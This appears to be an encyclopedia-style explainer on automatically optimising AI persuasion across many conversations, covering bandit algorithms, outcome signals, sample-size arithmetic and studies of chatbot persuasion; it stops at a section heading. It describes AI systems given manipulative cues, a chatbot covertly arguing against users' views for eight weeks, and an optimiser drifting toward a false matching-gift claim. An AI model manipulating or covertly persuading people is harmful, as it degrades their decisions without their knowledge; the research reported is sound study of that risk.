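# Automated optimisation of persuasion across many simultaneous conversations

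## What it means to optimise persuasion across conversations

Automated optimisation of persuasion is the use of software that talks with people to change what they think or do, measures which conversations worked, and adjusts how it talks to the next people accordingly. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the system, chooses the goal, such as a vote, a purchase, a vaccination or a donation. Such a system differs from a human persuader mostly in how quickly it gathers experience. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers, a number a chat system can hold in a day.

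Suppose a charity runs one. The charity has given it three strategies, a strategy being one general approach to persuading that can compete with others: giving facts about what a donation buys, telling the story of one child, or asking people about their own values. On the first day the system picks a strategy at random for each of 9,000 people and chats with another 1,000 about something unrelated. Every conversation ends with a donation button, and the system records who gives. With invented figures, the record might look like this:

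| Conversation | People, day 1 | Share who gave | Difference from unrelated chat | People, day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated chat | 1,000 | 6% | – | 1,000 |
| Facts | 3,000 | 9% | 3 points | 6,000 |
| Story | 3,000 | 8% | 2 points | 2,000 |
| Values | 3,000 | 6.5% | 0.5 points | 1,000 |

Overnight, the system updates its policy, the rule that decides what it says next, and uses the new version in every conversation the next day. If the donation rates hold, the 9,000 persuasive conversations bring in 765 donations on the second day, up from 705. A one-point gap between two groups of 3,000 may still be due to chance, so the system keeps telling some people the story and counting donations.

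### Policies, signals and effects

An experiment close to the charity's supplies the formal version of a policy. Athey, Byambadalai and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving*, asked people survey questions and then chose which charity to show them. Write X for what the system knows about a person, and number the available options from 1 to K. A policy π is a function that takes X and returns one of the options. The best policy, π*, is the one with the highest expected outcome:

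π* = arg max E[Y(π(X))]

where Y(k) is the outcome the person would produce under option k. If the policy had to show everyone the same charity, the best choice was Greenpeace. A policy free to choose by person kept Greenpeace for many people and picked the National Rifle Association for those who felt strongly about the right to bear arms. The gains from targeting by political leaning were modest: showing liberals Planned Parenthood instead of Greenpeace raised their average outcome by 7.2%, and showing conservatives the rifle association raised theirs by 2.6%.

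When the policy is a language model with its instructions, X includes everything the two parties have said so far, and the options are all the replies the model could write.

Y stands for the outcome signal, the measurement that the operator takes as evidence that a conversation worked. It is rarely what the operator actually wants. Athey and colleagues, for example, recorded how people felt about donating as a stand-in for money. The choice of signal matters because the system learns whatever the signal rewards. In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) put a small talking robot in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days and let it learn, after every conversation, how fast to speak and how much to say. They used the same learning method with three different signals, for 480 conversations each. When success meant a satisfaction rating of at least 6 out of 7,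 the robot spoke at normal speed and in detail in half of its conversations. When success meant that the visitor said thank you or goodbye, it gave short answers about three-quarters of the time. When success meant a conversation of two or more exchanges, it most often gave slow, short answers. The robot was giving directions, which is some way from persuasion. Shoppers also differ from day to day, so the signal may not explain all of the difference.

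Even a good signal has to be compared with a control group, because some of the charity's 270 donors in the facts group would have given anyway. The control group is the 1,000 people who had the unrelated chat, and their donation rate gives a rough estimate of how many would have. The persuasive effect is the average outcome among people who had the persuasive conversation minus the average in the control group, in percentage points (pp). In the facts group 9% gave, compared with 6% in the control group, so the effect of the facts strategy is 3 pp.

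Hackenburg and colleagues measured a charity appeal this way. Each person being persuaded had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, a conversation with the model Claude Opus 4.6 raised giving by an average of 21.3 pence per person, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not carry over to real donations. That is a fair worry about the size of the effect, and it also applies to any system that learns from such small stakes.

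### Three loops

Systems of this kind involve three feedback loops, which run at different speeds.

- The **conversation loop** takes seconds. A persuadee objects that charities waste money, and the next reply deals with the objection.
- In the **learning loop**, the outcomes of finished conversations change the policy for later conversations, usually with other people. One turn takes a day at the imaginary charity and took a few minutes in the shopping mall.
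- The **audience loop** is slower and harder to see. People who have already heard an appeal respond differently from people who have not, so the system's past conversations alter the data it learns from.

A system can have a conversation loop without a learning loop, as in the Save the Children experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues told the model to use concrete facts about what individual donations achieve, a single strategy they had taken from earlier research and preregistered. The model answered each person's doubts as they came up, but it used the same strategy with all 1,528 people. The 21 pence therefore measure what a fixed policy can do. Far fewer experiments provide evidence on how much a learning loop would add.

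*Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria* (Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey, 2022) tested a Facebook Messenger chatbot designed to discourage people from sharing false posts about COVID-19. The system had a learning loop but almost no conversation loop. The bot asked survey questions and delivered one of 40 fixed combinations of tips, nudges and warning labels. After each batch of participants, the software became more likely to assign combinations that had worked for earlier participants with similar characteristics. Over 4,761 participants, this made little difference. On a scale that subtracts a point for each false post a person would share and adds half a point for each true one, the average was −0.445, against an estimated −0.456 if the software had kept assigning combinations evenly, a difference well within chance. The researchers suspect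 that misleading early results steered the algorithm before it had enough data.

*DiPS* (2026) combines the two loops. Its software learns from stored dialogues to give a high value to persuasion styles that led to success and a low value to those that appeared in failed ones. It then uses these values to choose a style at every turn, so the style can change during a conversation.

### Persuasion and manipulation

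El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, a paper led from Google DeepMind, and much later work uses their distinction. Rational persuasion changes beliefs or behaviour by supplying relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation changes them by "exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information", in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" for both. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses it only for the honest kind, in which people get reasons they can inspect and reject.

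El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm. Outcome harm comes from what the person comes to believe or do, and even honest persuasion can cause it. For example, accurate advice about calories may hurt someone who is already underweight. Process harm comes from the manipulation itself, regardless of its outcome. They admit that honest persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach can cite good medical evidence and shame a client's body in the same session.

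Suppose the charity's system tries two new approaches. One explains accurately what £10 buys. The other falsely announces that a rich donor will double every gift made in the next hour. A donation after either conversation is recorded as the same success. The formula for π* includes the outcome but not how it came about, so an optimiser that receives only outcomes has no basis for telling the two approaches apart. The policy moves towards the false announcement if it brings in half a point more, and away from it if it brings in half a point less. A person reading the transcripts would spot the lie, but nobody reads 10,000 transcripts a day. El-Sayed and colleagues count this lack of human review among their reasons for treating AI persuasion as a new kind of risk.

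Manipulation seems to improve results in some cases but not others. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. In one version, the researchers instructed Google's Gemini 3 Pro to use specific manipulative cues. In another, they gave it a hidden goal and told it not to deceive. They counted the cues in the conversations and separately measured changes in belief and behaviour. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict success. So optimisation need not drift towards manipulation, but to know whether it has, an operator must measure the conversations as well as the results. The researchers called their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because honest reasons and manipulative cues may both contribute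 to the same change of mind.

### From split tests to persuasion profiles

Direct-mail advertisers ran the learning loop on paper. They mailed two versions of a letter to random halves of a mailing list, with a different code on each version's reply card, and next time sent the letter that drew more replies. Each round took weeks. On the web, the same procedure is called an A/B test and takes hours or days. Facebook has described routinely testing changes on small groups, looking at the data immediately and adapting its products daily.

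The idea of computers as persuaders in their own right owes much to the psychologist B. J. Fogg, who coined the word "captology", from "computers as persuasive technology", as a Stanford graduate student in 1993 (MIT Technology Review, 2010). In *Mass Interpersonal Persuasion*, Fogg (2008) argued that Facebook Platform, which let outside developers build applications inside the social network, had brought a new form of influence. Fogg listed six components that had never before been combined in one system: a persuasive experience, automated structure, social distribution, a rapid cycle, a huge social graph and measured impact. A learning loop needs the rapid cycle and the measured impact. Friends still provided the personal touch by passing the applications on to each other.

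Maurits Kaptein, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, used persuasion profiles to learn about each person separately. A persuasion profile is a running estimate of how well each of several influence principles works on one person. The principles came from the psychologist Robert Cialdini and include authority (experts recommend this), consensus (people like you do this) and scarcity (this is running out). The case for profiles was that averages hide differences between people. Earlier work by Kaptein and Dean Eckles had found that appeals to authority raise compliance overall but can backfire on up to 35% of people. In *Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting*, Kaptein (2011) tested what may have been the first working system to build such profiles during use, and reported higher revenue than with a non-adaptive version.

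Kaptein and van Halteren (2012), in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, explain the arithmetic. Suppose a message has worked k times out of n on one person, and its average success rate across people is μ. The estimate for that person is

(k + Mμ) / (n + M)

where M sets how many observations the average is worth. Take a message that works on 70% of people but has worked on this person only 3 times in 10. With M at 10, the estimate is 50%. After 27 successes in 90 attempts it falls to 34%, because the person's own history now outweighs everyone else's. To choose a message, the system makes a random draw for each one from the range of plausible success rates and sends the message with the highest draw. Good messages go out often, and uncertain ones still get a chance. This makes it a bandit algorithm, a method that favours the strategies doing well while still testing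 the others.

They tested the system on 1,129 users of a commercial activity monitor who needed email reminders to upload their data. An email counted as a success if the user uploaded within 24 hours of opening it, and the system updated its profiles daily. The plain reminder, which used no influence principle, had the highest raw success rate, at 28.5%, against 26.3% for the adaptive system. All reminders became less effective as a person received more of them, which is a very simple case of the audience loop. The adaptive emails lost effectiveness more slowly than the plain reminder or the message that had scored best in a pretest. But they did not do significantly better than randomly chosen messages, so variety alone may explain much of the benefit.

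### What language models added

Kaptein and van Halteren's system chose among seven versions of an email, and the chatbot in Kenya and Nigeria chose among 40 combinations. People had written the content beforehand, and the software could learn only which item to send. A language model writes every reply, so an operator can vary the content of a whole conversation, including which facts come up, in what order, and how the model responds when the persuadee disagrees. The operator gives the model a strategy as an instruction, and the model carries it out differently with each person.

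The record also becomes richer, because a transcript holds everything either party said. Hackenburg and colleagues measured information density by counting the fact-checkable claims in the political conversations they studied. Unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

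An operator who finds such a pattern can put it into the next version of the policy. Researchers have been doing this by hand. The "information-provision" strategy that Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models for political topics had performed best in an earlier set of experiments. That process relied on published papers and took months. Software can speed it up by training a model on the transcripts and their outcomes, which makes replies like the successful ones more likely even if nobody has identified what they have in common. Such training ignores anything the outcome measure leaves out, such as whether claims are true. In the same 13 groups, the number of accurate claims predicted the persuasive effect less well than the total number of claims, true or false.

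## Measuring outcomes and finding out which strategy works

The imaginary charity can measure its results easily, because it wants donations and each person gives or doesn't within minutes. A political campaign wants votes in November but has to decide in September how its system should talk to people, so it needs something it can measure sooner. It then has to work out how many conversations it needs to tell a better strategy from a lucky one.

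### Outcome signals

Operators can choose among several signals, and the convenient ones tend to be further from what they want.

| Signal | Delay | Noise | Cost to collect | Closeness to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude rating | Seconds | Moderate, or low if the person also gave a rating beforehand | A survey payment per person | Good if the goal is opinion, doubtful if it is action |
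| Petition signature | Minutes | High, since each person supplies only a yes or a no | Little | A real act, but an easy one |
| Donation | Minutes to days | High, since amounts vary widely | Little | Very close for a charity |
| Purchase | Minutes to weeks | High, since few people buy | Little, if the seller runs the system | Very close for a seller, apart from returns |
| Continued chatting | Seconds | Low | Nothing | Poor, unless the operator sells attention |
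| Vote | Weeks or months | Very high | Turnout is on record, but choices require a survey | The goal itself for a campaign |

Votes are the hardest outcome to use. In the United States, public records show who voted but not for whom, so a campaign has to ask people how they voted. People also misreport whether they voted at all. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Bond and colleagues ran an experiment with 61 million Facebook users, some of whom saw a message encouraging them to vote. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French work on how people respond to fake news, reports that adding social encouragement to the message raised the share who said they had voted by 2.08% but raised actual turnout by 0.39%. Measuring the gain from self-reports would have overstated it about fivefold.

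Continued chatting is easy to measure immediately, but it can be a misleading sign of success. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes a month-long randomised trial in which 3,500 people talked with AI systems that were relationship-seeking to varying degrees. People came to want more AI companionship while enjoying it less. A system that counted long conversations as successes would have recorded steady progress despite the fall in enjoyment.

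Measurements of real behaviour online can also be noisy for practical reasons. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, researchers tried to show Twitter/X users a video about manipulation and then tracked what those users posted. Only about a quarter of the people who came across the video watched it. The platform also matched the researchers' list of users so loosely that the researchers could not tell which people in their sample the platform had targeted.

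### Ratings and real actions

Operators usually settle for attitude ratings, which they can collect from everybody within seconds. Most published research on AI persuasion also relies on them. But *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of AI avatars and environmental behaviour, points out that effects on beliefs, intentions and behaviour are not interchangeable. An operator who rewards high ratings is assuming that the strategies that change people's minds also get them to act.

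The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has tested that bet on a large scale. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. They were part of a programme that covers dozens of studies and more than 80,000 participants, according to AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). An AI model spent about seven minutes trying to get each person in the treatment group to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects ranging from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. People in the control group chatted about something neutral, such as recycling. Signing took some effort, because a person had to open a separate website, enter their full name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation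 behind the petition, and press the button.

The conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (September 2025). In the second (March 2026), it raised signing by 19.7 percentage points, from about 21% to about 40%.

The first experiment also measured other actions, and the persuasive AI did not affect them all as strongly. People could give the organisation part of a bonus of between 50p and £4, and those who had talked with the AI gave 8p more on average. People could also click on the screen up to 100 times to raise 3p a click, and those who had talked with the AI clicked 2.3 more times. The effect on clicks was no longer statistically significant when one petition, about child poverty, was excluded. An operator who optimises for behaviour therefore also has to choose which behaviour to measure.

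Hackenburg and colleagues then compared effects on signing with effects on people's rated support for the petition. A correlation near 1 would mean that the strategies that changed ratings most also won the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Neither figure is precise, because each is based on so few points. A rough 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.55 for the first and from −0.6 to nearly 0.8 for the second, so there could still be a moderate correlation.

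The results for one strategy are more convincing. Giving people facts and evidence about the issue was among the best ways to raise their support, but it was the worst of the eight strategies at getting them to sign. It raised the signing rate by 16.2 pp, compared with 21.2 pp for helping people plan when and how they would act and 23.7 pp for letting the model mix all the other strategies freely. A system that learned from ratings would probably have chosen facts and evidence, and so collected up to 75 fewer signatures per 1,000 conversations than it could have with another strategy.

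In an exploratory analysis, the effect on attitudes came mostly from people who did not already support the petition, while the effect on signing came mostly from people who did. If that holds up, rewarding a system for attitude ratings teaches it to target sceptics, while rewarding it for signatures teaches it to target supporters who have not yet signed.

Measures of attitudes and actions sometimes favour the same persuader. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with professional canvassers, AI did better on both ratings and donations. Ratings may be good enough to tell a strong persuader from a weak one but still be a poor guide to which strategy the strong one should use. The petition experiments also had a captive audience, because Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part, and signing a petition is a small request compared with getting vaccinated or changing a diet.

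### How many conversations a comparison takes

An operator can compare two strategies by trying each on n people and averaging the outcomes. If outcomes vary from person to person with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

By convention, researchers treat a gap as real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Two equally good strategies produce a gap that large only 5% of the time. Researchers also want a good chance, usually 80%, of noticing a difference that does exist. For that, the true difference δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the line:

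δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of people per strategy:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

On a 100-point attitude scale, the standard deviation σ might be 25 points. The operator would then need 9,800 people for each strategy to detect a difference of 1 point, and 39,200 to detect half a point, because halving the difference quadruples the required sample size.

When the outcome is a yes or a no, σ² equals p(1 − p), where p is the average success rate. Suppose 2.0% of the people who talk to a shop's system buy something under one strategy, and 2.2% do under another. The second strategy produces 10% more sales, a gain that would matter to the shop, but detecting it takes about 80,000 conversations per strategy. Many real campaigns have response rates this low or lower.

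The imaginary charity saw 9% of people give after hearing facts and 8% after hearing a story, with 3,000 people in each group. To be reasonably sure of detecting a difference that size, it would need about 12,200 people in each group. At 10,000 conversations a day, it could reach that number in less than three days.

Asking people for their view before the conversation can greatly reduce the number of people needed. Most of the variation in final ratings has nothing to do with the conversation, since people who liked an idea before usually like it afterwards, so the operator can compare each person's final rating with the one their first rating would predict. If the correlation between the two ratings is r, the variance falls to 1 − r² of its original value, and n shrinks in proportion. The 9,800 people become 7,350 at r = 0.5, about 3,500 at r = 0.8, and about 1,900 at r = 0.9.

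Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for prior support in this way. The adjustment helps much less when the outcome is an action, because a person's opinion poorly predicts whether they will sign or buy something in the next ten minutes. If the two have a correlation of 0.3, the adjustment reduces the required sample by only 9%. The signal closest to the goal therefore often requires the largest sample.

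*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 3,160 registered voters in the United States used a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation as part of a survey. The single conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.034 for the eight weeks of persuasion.

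Without adjusting for people's earlier answers, the formula requires about 120 people per group to detect the larger effect and about 13,600 to detect the smaller one. Velez and colleagues had final answers from roughly 1,150 people in the stealth group and 1,400 in the comparison groups. A plain comparison of groups that size has a standard error of about 0.040, which is larger than the effect. They report a standard error of 0.018, about what we would expect if earlier answers predicted later ones with a correlation of 0.89. At that correlation, adjusting for earlier answers improves precision as much as a fivefold increase in the sample would.

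They also recoded one of their survey questions as a yes-or-no vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month. On that measure, the stealth chatbot gained 1 percentage point with a standard error of 1.36, so the effect could easily have been zero. Recoding a graded answer as a vote discards small shifts in opinion that don't change how a person would vote.

Effects are also harder to measure when some people never hear the argument. Even after changes to the platform that encouraged talk about economics, 40% of the stealth group never had a conversation in which basic income came up. If only a fraction f of a group gets the message, the average effect falls from δ to fδ, and the number of people needed to detect it rises by a factor of 1/f². That is 2.8 times as many people at 60% exposure, and 16 times as many for a video that a quarter of the audience watches.

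### Learning while persuading

So far this section has treated testing strategies and using the results as separate stages, as they are for a researcher. A deployed system is also trying to persuade people during the test, and each conversation in which it uses a weaker strategy is less likely to succeed. It therefore has to balance exploration (trying strategies to learn how well they work) against exploitation (using the one that looks best).

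Suppose the charity can use 10,000 conversations to try three new strategies. The strategies succeed 8%, 10% and 12% of the time, but the charity doesn't know this.

| Plan | Expected successes if the charity picks the right winner | Average, allowing for wrong picks |
|---|---|---|
| Split all conversations equally | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Test each strategy 1,500 times, then commit to the best | 1,110 | 1,106 |
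| Test each strategy 500 times, then commit to the best | 1,170 | 1,140 |
| Know the best strategy from the start | 1,200 | 1,200 |

In the second plan, the 4,500 test conversations produce 450 successes, and the remaining 5,500 produce 660 at a rate of 12%. The shortfall from 1,200 is called regret. Here it is 90, with 60 from the 1,500 conversations that used the worst strategy and 30 from those that used the middle one.

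A shorter test wastes fewer conversations but makes more mistakes. The 12% strategy fails to rank first about one time in six after 500 tries of each strategy, and about one time in 25 after 1,500. The shorter test still does better on average in this example, because a wrong pick is usually the 10% strategy, which is only two percentage points worse. If the charity had a million conversations ahead of it, the benefit of a longer test would easily outweigh the extra conversations wasted. The right length depends on how much the strategies' success rates differ, which is what the charity is running the test to find out.

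### Thompson sampling

Bandit algorithms get round this by never fixing the length of the test. One of the oldest and simplest is Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933. Kaptein and van Halteren's email system used it. For outcomes that are either a success or a failure, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out the procedure in a few lines:

1. Keep two counts for each strategy, successes S and failures F, both starting at zero.
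2. When a new conversation begins, draw one random number for each strategy from the distribution Beta(S + 1, F + 1).
3. Use the strategy with the highest number.
4. When the outcome arrives, add 1 to that strategy's S or F, and go back to step 2.

A Beta distribution describes how plausible each possible success rate is. Its height at a rate x is proportional to x^(α−1) × (1 − x)^(β−1), and its average is α/(α + β). With no data, both parameters are 1 and the curve is flat, so every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. After each conversation, the system multiplies the height at each rate x by the probability of the observed result. That probability is x for a success, which raises α by 1, and 1 − x for a failure, which raises β by 1. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) gives this simple update as the reason for using Beta distributions. As the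 two parameters grow, the curve narrows around its average.

If the charity's three strategies have 8, 10 and 12 successes after 100 conversations each, their distributions are Beta(9, 93), Beta(11, 91) and Beta(13, 89). These overlap heavily, so the best strategy gets the highest draw only about 60% of the time, the middle one about 30% and the worst about 10%. If the best strategy is used next and fails, its distribution becomes Beta(13, 90), and its chance of getting the highest draw falls slightly. After 1,000 conversations each at the same success rates, the best strategy gets the highest draw about 92% of the time and the worst about 0.1%.

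The system therefore runs its tests where the results might change its choice of strategy. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives an example with three options in which the algorithm picks the first 82% of the time, the third 18% of the time and the second practically never. The second is almost certainly worse than the first, so testing it again would provide no useful information, but the third still has a chance of being the best.

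The random draws matter even more when a system holds many conversations at once. Suppose 1,000 people start chatting in the same minute, before any new outcomes have arrived. An algorithm that always used the strategy with the best results so far would give all 1,000 the same one. Thompson sampling makes a separate draw for each person, so the other strategies get tested too. This is more important when outcomes arrive slowly, because a system that waits a week for donations will have talked to tens of thousands of people before it learns anything from the first.

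Total regret is also guaranteed to grow no faster than a constant times √(KT ln T), where K is the number of strategies and T is the number of conversations. Going from 10,000 conversations to a million multiplies this bound by only about 12, so regret per conversation shrinks towards zero as the number of conversations grows. The guarantee assumes that success rates stay constant, but the audience loop can change them.

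### Matching strategies to people

A contextual bandit also takes account of what the system knows about the person, such as their age or their answers to a few questions. It fits a model that predicts the outcome from the strategy and those characteristics together, and uses each strategy in proportion to the chance that it is the best for a person like this. Athey and colleagues used this kind of method in their charity experiment.

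Their work also shows a conflict between getting good results during the test and learning the most from it. They ran simulations based on pilot data, with eight charities and 3,000 participants, half of them used for learning. In the version where people differed most, a form of Thompson sampling cut regret during learning by about 25% compared with showing every charity equally often. But the final policy learned from its data was 0.6% worse, because the algorithm had dropped some charities before there was enough data to tell whom they suited.

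Athey and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that was slower to abandon weak charities, because it guaranteed each charity a minimum share of people. With their settings, an unpromising charity still had roughly an 8% chance of being picked after 1,500 people, compared with 12.5% under an equal split. In the simulations, this algorithm cut regret by 20% and produced a final policy about 1% better than the equal split did. An operator who expects to use a policy for years might accept a worse first month for that 1%, but one running a two-week appeal would not.

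Matching the option to the person may not help when one option appeals to everyone. In an earlier pilot, the list of charities included the Salvation Army, which liberals and conservatives both liked. Policies that chose a charity for each person did no better, within the margin of error, than showing everyone the Salvation Army. The researchers took it off the list for the main experiment so that personalisation could improve the results.

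Learning which strategy suits which people also takes a lot of data. Suppose the charity wants to know whether facts beat stories by more among older people than among younger ones. It has to compare the gap between facts and stories in the two age groups, and each gap is measured on half the sample. The standard error is twice that of the overall comparison between facts and stories, so detecting a difference of the same size takes four times as many people. If the gaps differ by half as much as the two strategies do overall, it takes 16 times as many.

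The characteristics can include what a person has just said, in which case the bandit picks a move at each turn. In *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (2026), a contextual bandit selects the next action in a discussion and a language model puts it into words. The paper cites earlier researchers who regarded the use of bandits to manage dialogue as underdeveloped. One difficulty is that when a person donates after ten turns, the system cannot tell from the donation alone which turn persuaded them.

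### False winners

Suppose the charity's language model writes 20 equally good strategies, and the charity measures the effect of each with a standard error of 1 pp. By chance, some will look better than they are and some worse, and the top one will seem, on average, about 1.9 pp better than the rest. If the charity then uses that strategy in every conversation, it will see no improvement.

Chance makes the top-scoring strategy look better than it is, and this effect grows with the number of candidates. The top scorer among 5 equally effective strategies appears about 1.2 percentage points better than average, and the top scorer among 100 appears about 2.5 points better. A language model can write 100 candidates in minutes, but unless the number of conversations also grows, each candidate is tested on fewer of them and its result is noisier.

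Usually some of the differences are real. If true effects vary between strategies with a standard deviation of τ, and each measurement has a standard error of s, then the share of an apparent advantage that is likely to last is

τ² / (τ² + s²)

If the strategies' true effects and the measurement error both have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, a strategy's true advantage over the average will be about half its measured advantage. The strategy that scores best out of 20 will look about 2.6 points better than average but really be about 1.3 points better. Kaptein and van Halteren's formula makes the same kind of correction by pulling each person's success rate towards the general average.

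In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested each of their eight strategies on about 1,000 people, so each signing rate has a standard error of roughly 1.5 percentage points (pp). If all eight strategies were equally effective, chance alone would typically have produced a gap of about 4.4 pp between the highest and lowest signing rates. The observed gap was 7.5 pp, and a test of whether all eight were equal gave p = 0.002, so some of the differences are probably real. But the combined strategy beat the runner-up by only 2.5 pp, with a standard error of about 2.2 pp. Confirming a lead of that size would take around 6,000 people per strategy.

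Bandit algorithms can also mistake a good strategy for a bad one. A strategy that succeeds 12% of the time has about an 8% chance of failing in all of its first 20 conversations. After such a start, the algorithm rarely uses it again, so the low estimate takes a long time to correct. Offer-Westort and colleagues suspected a similar problem when adapting did so little to improve their chatbot's results in Kenya and Nigeria.

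Testing the winning strategy again on people whose responses weren't used to choose it can expose a false winner. Athey and colleagues did this by stopping all learning halfway through their experiment. Of the later participants, 35% got the charity that the personalised policy picked for them, 35% got the best single charity and 30% got one at random. A company in a hurry may well skip this step, since it means continuing to give some people strategies that already look inferior.

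### What testing gained election campaigns

American campaigns have tested their advertisements in this way for years and mostly kept the results private. In 2024, Hewitt and colleagues published an analysis of 146 experiments that the testing company Swayable had run for Democratic and other left-leaning groups during the 2018 and 2020 elections. The experiments covered 617 video ads. In each experiment, people watched either one of a campaign's ads or an unrelated public-service video, then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. Swayable supplied every experiment that met the criteria, so campaigns could not withhold unfavourable results.

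The average ad moved voting intentions by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale in 2018. In 2020 it moved them by 0.8 points in the presidential race and 1.2 points in other races. After removing the variation due to chance, Hewitt and colleagues estimated that the standard deviation of ads' true effects was about half the average effect, so an ad 50% more effective than average was not unusual.

Given that ratio, the best of 5 ads would be about 60% more effective than an average one, and the best of 20 would be nearly twice as effective. A campaign could gain this much only if it measured true effects perfectly, and real tests fall short because the differences between ads are so small. In the 2020 presidential race, true effects had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. With σ at 25 points, telling apart two ads that differ by 0.3 points takes about 109,000 people per ad. That falls to about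 10,600 if earlier views predict later ones with a correlation of 0.95, as they might in a race where most people have made up their minds.

Hewitt and colleagues used simulations to estimate how much ad testing is worth to a campaign. They started from an earlier estimate that winning a vote through television costs about $200. In the simulations, campaigns with media budgets of $500,000 to $5 million did best when they spent 10% to 13% of the budget on making and testing alternative ads. Richer campaigns gained more because they could afford bigger tests and then show the winning ad to more people. They paid around $50 less per vote than small campaigns. These figures are calculations of what campaigns could gain, and nobody measured whether campaigns won extra votes.

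The campaigns' consultants and many academics had theories about what makes an ad work. Research assistants coded the ads for features such as tone, emotion, type of messenger and use of facts, and Hewitt and colleagues checked whether any of these predicted an ad's success. They found a consistent, statistically significant relationship across elections in only one of 39 possible cases. Pushier ads made people like candidates more in both sets of 2020 races, but had no such consistent effect on voting intentions. Features associated with stronger ads in 2018 were not associated with stronger ads in 2020.

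Individual ads performed more consistently. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed several studies that had tested policy ads twice, six months apart, and found that ads that did well the first time tended to do well again. Another team had measured seven presidential ads at several points in one election and found similar effects each time. So a message that outperforms others seems to keep doing so for some months, but lessons about why it won do not transfer to the next election. This is a reason for an automated system to keep testing messages rather than rely on a fixed set of rules.

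Swayable's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* takes a similar view of topics. The company tested messages for most congressional campaigns in closely fought districts in 2025. It advises against comparing the average performance of different issues and points instead to the top 10% of ads, which it says can persuade whatever issue a campaign highlights. Swayable sells tests, and this evidence is weaker than it looks. Even if all ads on a topic were equally good, the top tenth by measured effect would, by chance, score on average about 1.8 standard errors above the rest.

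All these results rest on ratings that people gave straight after watching an ad. To estimate effects on votes, Hewitt and colleagues had to assume that effects shrink in proportion, so that an ad twice as effective in a survey is also twice as effective on election day. They acknowledged that nobody had tested this. In support, they cited a 2021 review by the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe and a 2015 review by Alexander Coppock and Donald Green, which found that results from surveys and laboratories corresponded well with results on behaviour or in the field. Two years later the petition study, which Hewitt co-wrote, cited the same two reviews as evidence that effects on attitudes and on behaviour do not always correspond.

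## Training a model on the record of past conversations

A charity can learn from a bandit algorithm that facts bring in more donations than stories, but the algorithm can't make the system better at presenting the facts. To improve that, the operator has to use the transcripts, and there are four main ways to train a better policy from them.

| Method | What it learns from | What it changes | Extra work for each reply |
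|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting instructions | Which approaches did well | The text that tells the model what to do | None |
| Fine-tuning on successes | Transcripts of conversations that worked | The model's weights, the numbers that determine its output | None |
| Reward model with best-of-k selection | All transcripts and their outcomes | Which of k possible replies the system sends | Writing and scoring k replies |
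| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for conversations the model holds during training | The model's weights | None |

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested all of these except reinforcement learning. It reports three experiments with British adults, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. The experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but some people took part more than once, so the number of individuals was 42,357. Each person rated a policy from 0 to 100, talked with a model meant to persuade them to support it, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about something harmless, such as dogs or iPhones. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

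The experiments completed one cycle of a learning loop. The researchers trained models on conversations from the first experiment, then used the second and third to measure whether the training had worked.

### Rewriting the instructions

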